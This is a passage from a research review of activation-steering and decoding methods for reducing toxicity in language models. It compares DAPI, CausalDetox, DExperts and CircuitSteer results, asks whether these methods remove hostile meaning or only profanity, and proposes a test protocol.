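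They therefore fitted five vectors, for insults, identity attacks, obscenity, threats and other toxicity, with a penalty for vectors that were too similar to each other. Before each new token, the method picks the vector most similar to the average activations of the text so far and subtracts it. If no vector has a positive similarity to that average, it subtracts nothing.

The test used the same 1,199 prompts as *Breaking Bad Tokens*. The researchers grouped the prompts by their highest-scoring Perspective attribute, then used Perspective to score GPT-2's continuations. The table gives the average scores, with the reduction from the unsteered score in brackets.

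| Kind of prompt | No steering | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 (48%) | 0.213 (53%) |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 (47%) | 0.108 (71%) |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 (41%) | 0.148 (72%) |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 (32%) | 0.139 (70%) |

The single vector worked least well on threats and identity attacks, which Waldis and colleagues found to depend less on single words than profanity does. We would expect this if the vector mainly represented profanity. A shortage of examples could also explain it, but not why separate vectors helped so much with insults, which had plenty of examples.

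The improvement doesn't show that the new vectors represent hostile meaning. The tokens closest to the identity-attack vector were words for gay people, such as "lesbians", and those closest to the threat vector included "kill" and "stabbing". Subtracting the identity-attack vector might therefore lower the score by making the model less likely to mention gay people at all. Harmless prompts about the same groups would show whether this happens, but the test didn't include any.

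Such a side effect is more likely because DAPI intervenes in the last layer, whose hidden state the model converts directly into logits. If x is that hidden state and e is the vector for a particular token, the token's logit is e·x. Subtracting αw, a probe vector w multiplied by a strength α, changes the logit to

e·(x − αw) = e·x − α(e·w).

The token's logit falls by α(e·w), whatever the rest of the sentence is. Once w and α are fixed, the method therefore works much like SWAI's table of word scores. It may still remove some hostile meaning indirectly, because avoiding one word can change what the model writes afterwards.

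Much of DAPI's success also came from the vector for "other" toxicity, fitted on toxic comments outside the four named categories. The tokens closest to it were swear words and words such as "disgusting" and "filthy". When the researchers removed this vector from a simpler version of the method, the toxicity score rose from 0.140 to 0.274, above the 0.224 they reached with a single vector.

DAPI lowered toxicity by 37 per cent on FairPrism, a dataset for studying fairness-related harms in generated text, compared with 79 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts. The single vector lowered it by 20 per cent on FairPrism and 46 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts. This pattern is consistent with both methods working best on rude words, although GPT-2's outputs on FairPrism were also less toxic to begin with. Four language-processing experts compared outputs for 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and picked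 DAPI's as less toxic more often than any other method's. The paper doesn't break their choices down by kind of toxicity.

### Steering on ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus

Wang and colleagues, who made the PARATOX pairs, tested steering on text with much less profanity. Their method, CausalDetox, steers some of the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. The models they steer typically have 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of 32 layers.

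An earlier method, inference-time intervention, chooses the heads whose outputs best predict toxicity. Wang and colleagues instead estimate each head's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that text would be toxic with a certain feature and would not be toxic without it. If Z is the feature and Y the label, this is

PNS = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y and Y(Z = z) = y),

where Y(Z = z) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to z. Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so the researchers estimate a lower bound. They use a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and from 32 numbers that summarise what the heads have in common, such as information about topic.

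They don't claim that this proves causation, but a further experiment supports their choice. Without any steering, switching off the 36 highest-ranked heads in Llama-3-8B lowered toxicity on ToxiGen by 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the 36 heads that best predicted toxicity.

The steering vector for each chosen head is the average difference between that head's outputs on the two sides of each pair. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four language models, with Detoxify as the scorer. The table gives the average score across the four models.

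| Source of prompts | No steering | Inference-time intervention | CausalDetox | Reduction with CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.149 | 29% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.261 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 32% |
| ParaDetox | 0.407 | 0.363 | 0.335 | 18% |

CausalDetox had a larger proportional effect on the two sources with little profanity, the opposite of what we would expect if it only removed swear words. But the researchers fitted separate vectors for each source, so the ToxiGen result doesn't show what a vector fitted on ordinary toxic/neutral pairs would do.

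The pairs may also contain more swearing than their sources. Vicuna's instructions were only to write a toxic version of each sentence, and 3,747 of the 6,514 source sentences from ToxiGen were harmless. Vicuna could easily make these toxic by adding an insult or a swear word. A word-list check of the toxic paraphrases would show how often Vicuna did this.

Wang and colleagues also tested vectors fitted on ToxiGen on the other datasets. In Llama-3-8B, these vectors lowered the ParaDetox score from 0.475 to 0.363, matching the result with ParaDetox's own vectors. In Mistral-7B, they lowered the score by less than half as much as ParaDetox's own vectors did. Testing ParaDetox vectors on ToxiGen would better show whether steering relies on profanity, because many ParaDetox rewrites only remove rude words. If those vectors worked equally well on ToxiGen, they would have to represent more than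 profanity. The paper reports transfers only from ToxiGen.

A second version of CausalDetox adapts the vector to each input. It finds the pairs whose activations are most similar to those of the input and averages their differences, giving the closest pairs more weight. It then mixes this local vector with the overall average:

v = (1 − λ)v_local + λv_global.

With 256 neighbours and λ = 0.25, this lowered Llama's ToxiGen score to 0.173, compared with 0.183 with the overall average alone. A local vector could in principle help with hostility expressed without profanity, because the profane pairs would influence it less.

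The paper's explanation for this improvement is doubtful. When the researchers shuffled the non-toxic sentences among the neighbours, toxicity returned to 0.248, almost the unsteered level. They conclude that each toxic sentence must be paired with its own rewrite. But the paper's formula for the shuffled vector is a plain average of differences, which shuffling doesn't change, as explained earlier. Something else must have changed, such as the weights or the set of sentences.

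Human ratings provide more direct evidence about meaning. Two of the researchers rated Llama's outputs for 60 prompts, 20 from each source, without knowing which method had produced each one. They were instructed to count implicit hostility as toxic, such as a claim without profanity that women should obey their husbands. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184 with CausalDetox. That is only about seven fewer toxic ratings out of 120, which could be chance. The paper gives no separate figure for ToxiGen.

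The paper also includes outputs in which the meaning clearly changed. In one, the unsteered model wrote that women should submit to their husbands because serving is their natural role. The steered model wrote that this notion is outdated and that mutual respect is better, a change that a swear-word filter could not make. The researchers selected the examples, so we can't tell how often this happened.

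### A direct comparison of explicit and implicit toxicity

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested one method on both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. The method, DExperts, leaves activations alone and combines the predictions of three models:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × [P_expert(token) / P_anti(token)]^α.

The base model here is GPT-2 Small. DExperts trained one copy of it, the expert, on harmless Jigsaw comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. A token becomes less likely if the anti-expert assigns it a higher probability than the expert does. Unlike SWAI's word scores, these probabilities depend on the preceding text, so DExperts could in principle detect a hostile claim as it develops.

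On RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2 per cent of outputs scored at least 0.5 on Perspective without DExperts, and none did with it. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5 per cent of outputs still reached 0.5 with DExperts. Surana and colleagues conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate, and suggest that the anti-expert's training data contained too little of it.

The results don't show whether DExperts removes hostile meaning, because they include no toxicity figure for ToxiGen without DExperts. DExperts removed most of the toxicity if 10 per cent of the outputs would otherwise have been toxic, but none if only 1.5 per cent would have been. The ToxiGen outputs could also be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave them more chance to include something toxic.

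Perspective is also a poor scorer for this comparison. It missed 72 per cent of the toxic texts in ToxiGen. If it missed the same share of toxic outputs here and flagged no harmless ones, about 5 per cent of the outputs with DExperts would be toxic, instead of 1.5 per cent. The gap between explicit and implicit toxicity could therefore be wider than the paper reports.

### What a lower toxicity score can hide

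A method can also lower toxicity by damaging the text. Researchers often check for this with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. High perplexity often means the text is incoherent, and very low perplexity can mean it repeats itself.

*CircuitSteer* shows how much steering methods can differ even when their toxicity scores are the same. It builds its vectors from sparse-autoencoder features that are active together in neighbouring layers and have similar directions. The researchers compared it with two versions of Panickssery and colleagues' average-difference method, using Gemma-2-2B and 100 harmless prompts.

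| Method | Average toxicity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0092 | 27.5 |
| CircuitSteer | 0.0006 | 30.4 |
| Average difference, first version | 0.0006 | 41.8 |
| Average difference, second version | 0.0006 | 46.0 |

Perplexity rose by 11 per cent with CircuitSteer and by 52 and 67 per cent with the other two methods. The toxicity scores don't show this difference, because they are the same for all three steered versions.

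On RealToxicityPrompts with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four methods lowered Detoxify's score by similar amounts, between 0.11 and 0.13. They also reduced perplexity to between 34 and 83 per cent of its original level, so some of the text may have been repetitive. When the researchers had a language model judge toxicity and fluency together, the average-difference method achieved its largest reductions in toxicity only where fluency dropped sharply.

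CausalDetox shows the same trade-off at high steering strength. Its strongest setting lowered Llama's score on ParaDetox to 0.011, but fluency fell from 1.47 without steering to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 2. Making text nonsensical removes its hostile meaning, but it isn't a useful way to detoxify a model's output.

A small fall in toxicity is weak evidence that a steering vector represents toxicity, because a random change can sometimes produce one too. When the CircuitSteer researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random one, steering still lowered Gemma's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, and perplexity hardly changed. The random version gave no usable result in Llama.

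The classifier that scores the output should also not be used to make the vector. This matters for methods such as *LocUS*, which rely on a classifier's labels, because a scorer that shares the vector's shortcut, such as treating profanity as toxicity, would miss hostile meaning that remains after the rude words are gone.

### A test protocol

The following test can show whether steering removes hostile meaning or only rude words. It uses text openings for a model to continue, because steering affects what the model writes next.

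1. Fit the vector on toxic/neutral pairs and fix the steering strength before looking at any test results. To compare several methods, set each to the strength that halves hostile output on ordinary profane prompts, and reject any setting that makes the text incoherent.

2. Prepare at least 100 prompts of each of three kinds. Intrinsic prompts should often lead to hostility without profanity. For example, "People like you should not" could continue with "have a say in this" or with "have to put up with this". Matched controls should mention the same groups and subjects but normally lead to harmless text. Harmless profanity could include openings such as "Damn, that was a bloody good".

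3. Generate text without steering, with the vector, with a random vector of the same length, and with a word-based method such as SWAI. The unsteered text shows how much hostility there was to remove, which is the figure missing from the DExperts comparison.

4. Have people judge whether each output is hostile and whether it makes sense, without telling them which method produced it. A language model can judge the rest if it agrees with people on every kind of text, including harmless profanity.

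5. Have the outputs judged again after replacing any rude words with mild ones, as in the removal test. If steering lowers the first hostility rating but not the second, it has removed only rude words.

6. Count rude words with a word list, and count mentions of the groups. Report both counts separately from the hostility ratings.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the three kinds of prompt.

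| What steering mainly removes | Intrinsic prompts | Harmless profanity | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude words | Hostility stays | Rude words disappear | Little change |
| Mentions of groups | Hostility falls | Little change | Group names disappear |
| Hostile meaning | Hostility falls | Rude words stay | Little change |
| Coherence | Hostility falls | Text stops making sense | Text stops making sense |

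The first row shows the pattern expected from a profanity shortcut. Real vectors will usually produce a mixture, like the vector in the earlier worked example, which affected profanity about five times as much as hostile meaning. Researchers should therefore report the size of each change and its uncertainty. If hostile outputs fall from 40 to 25 out of 100, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points. Using the same prompts with and without steering may narrow the interval.

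Published studies have already run parts of this test. Wang and colleagues steered models on prompts from ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus and collected a small set of blind human ratings. The DAPI researchers reported threats and identity attacks separately. The CircuitSteer researchers used harmless prompts, a random control, and a judge instructed not to count profanity without an attack as toxic. Goyal and colleagues' questions about swear words were a small test of how steering affects harmless text about profanity.

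None of the results described here compares all three kinds of prompt or reports rude words separately from hostility. Researchers who saved their outputs could add the word counts and the second round of judging, and would need to run a language model again only for the kinds of prompt they left out.
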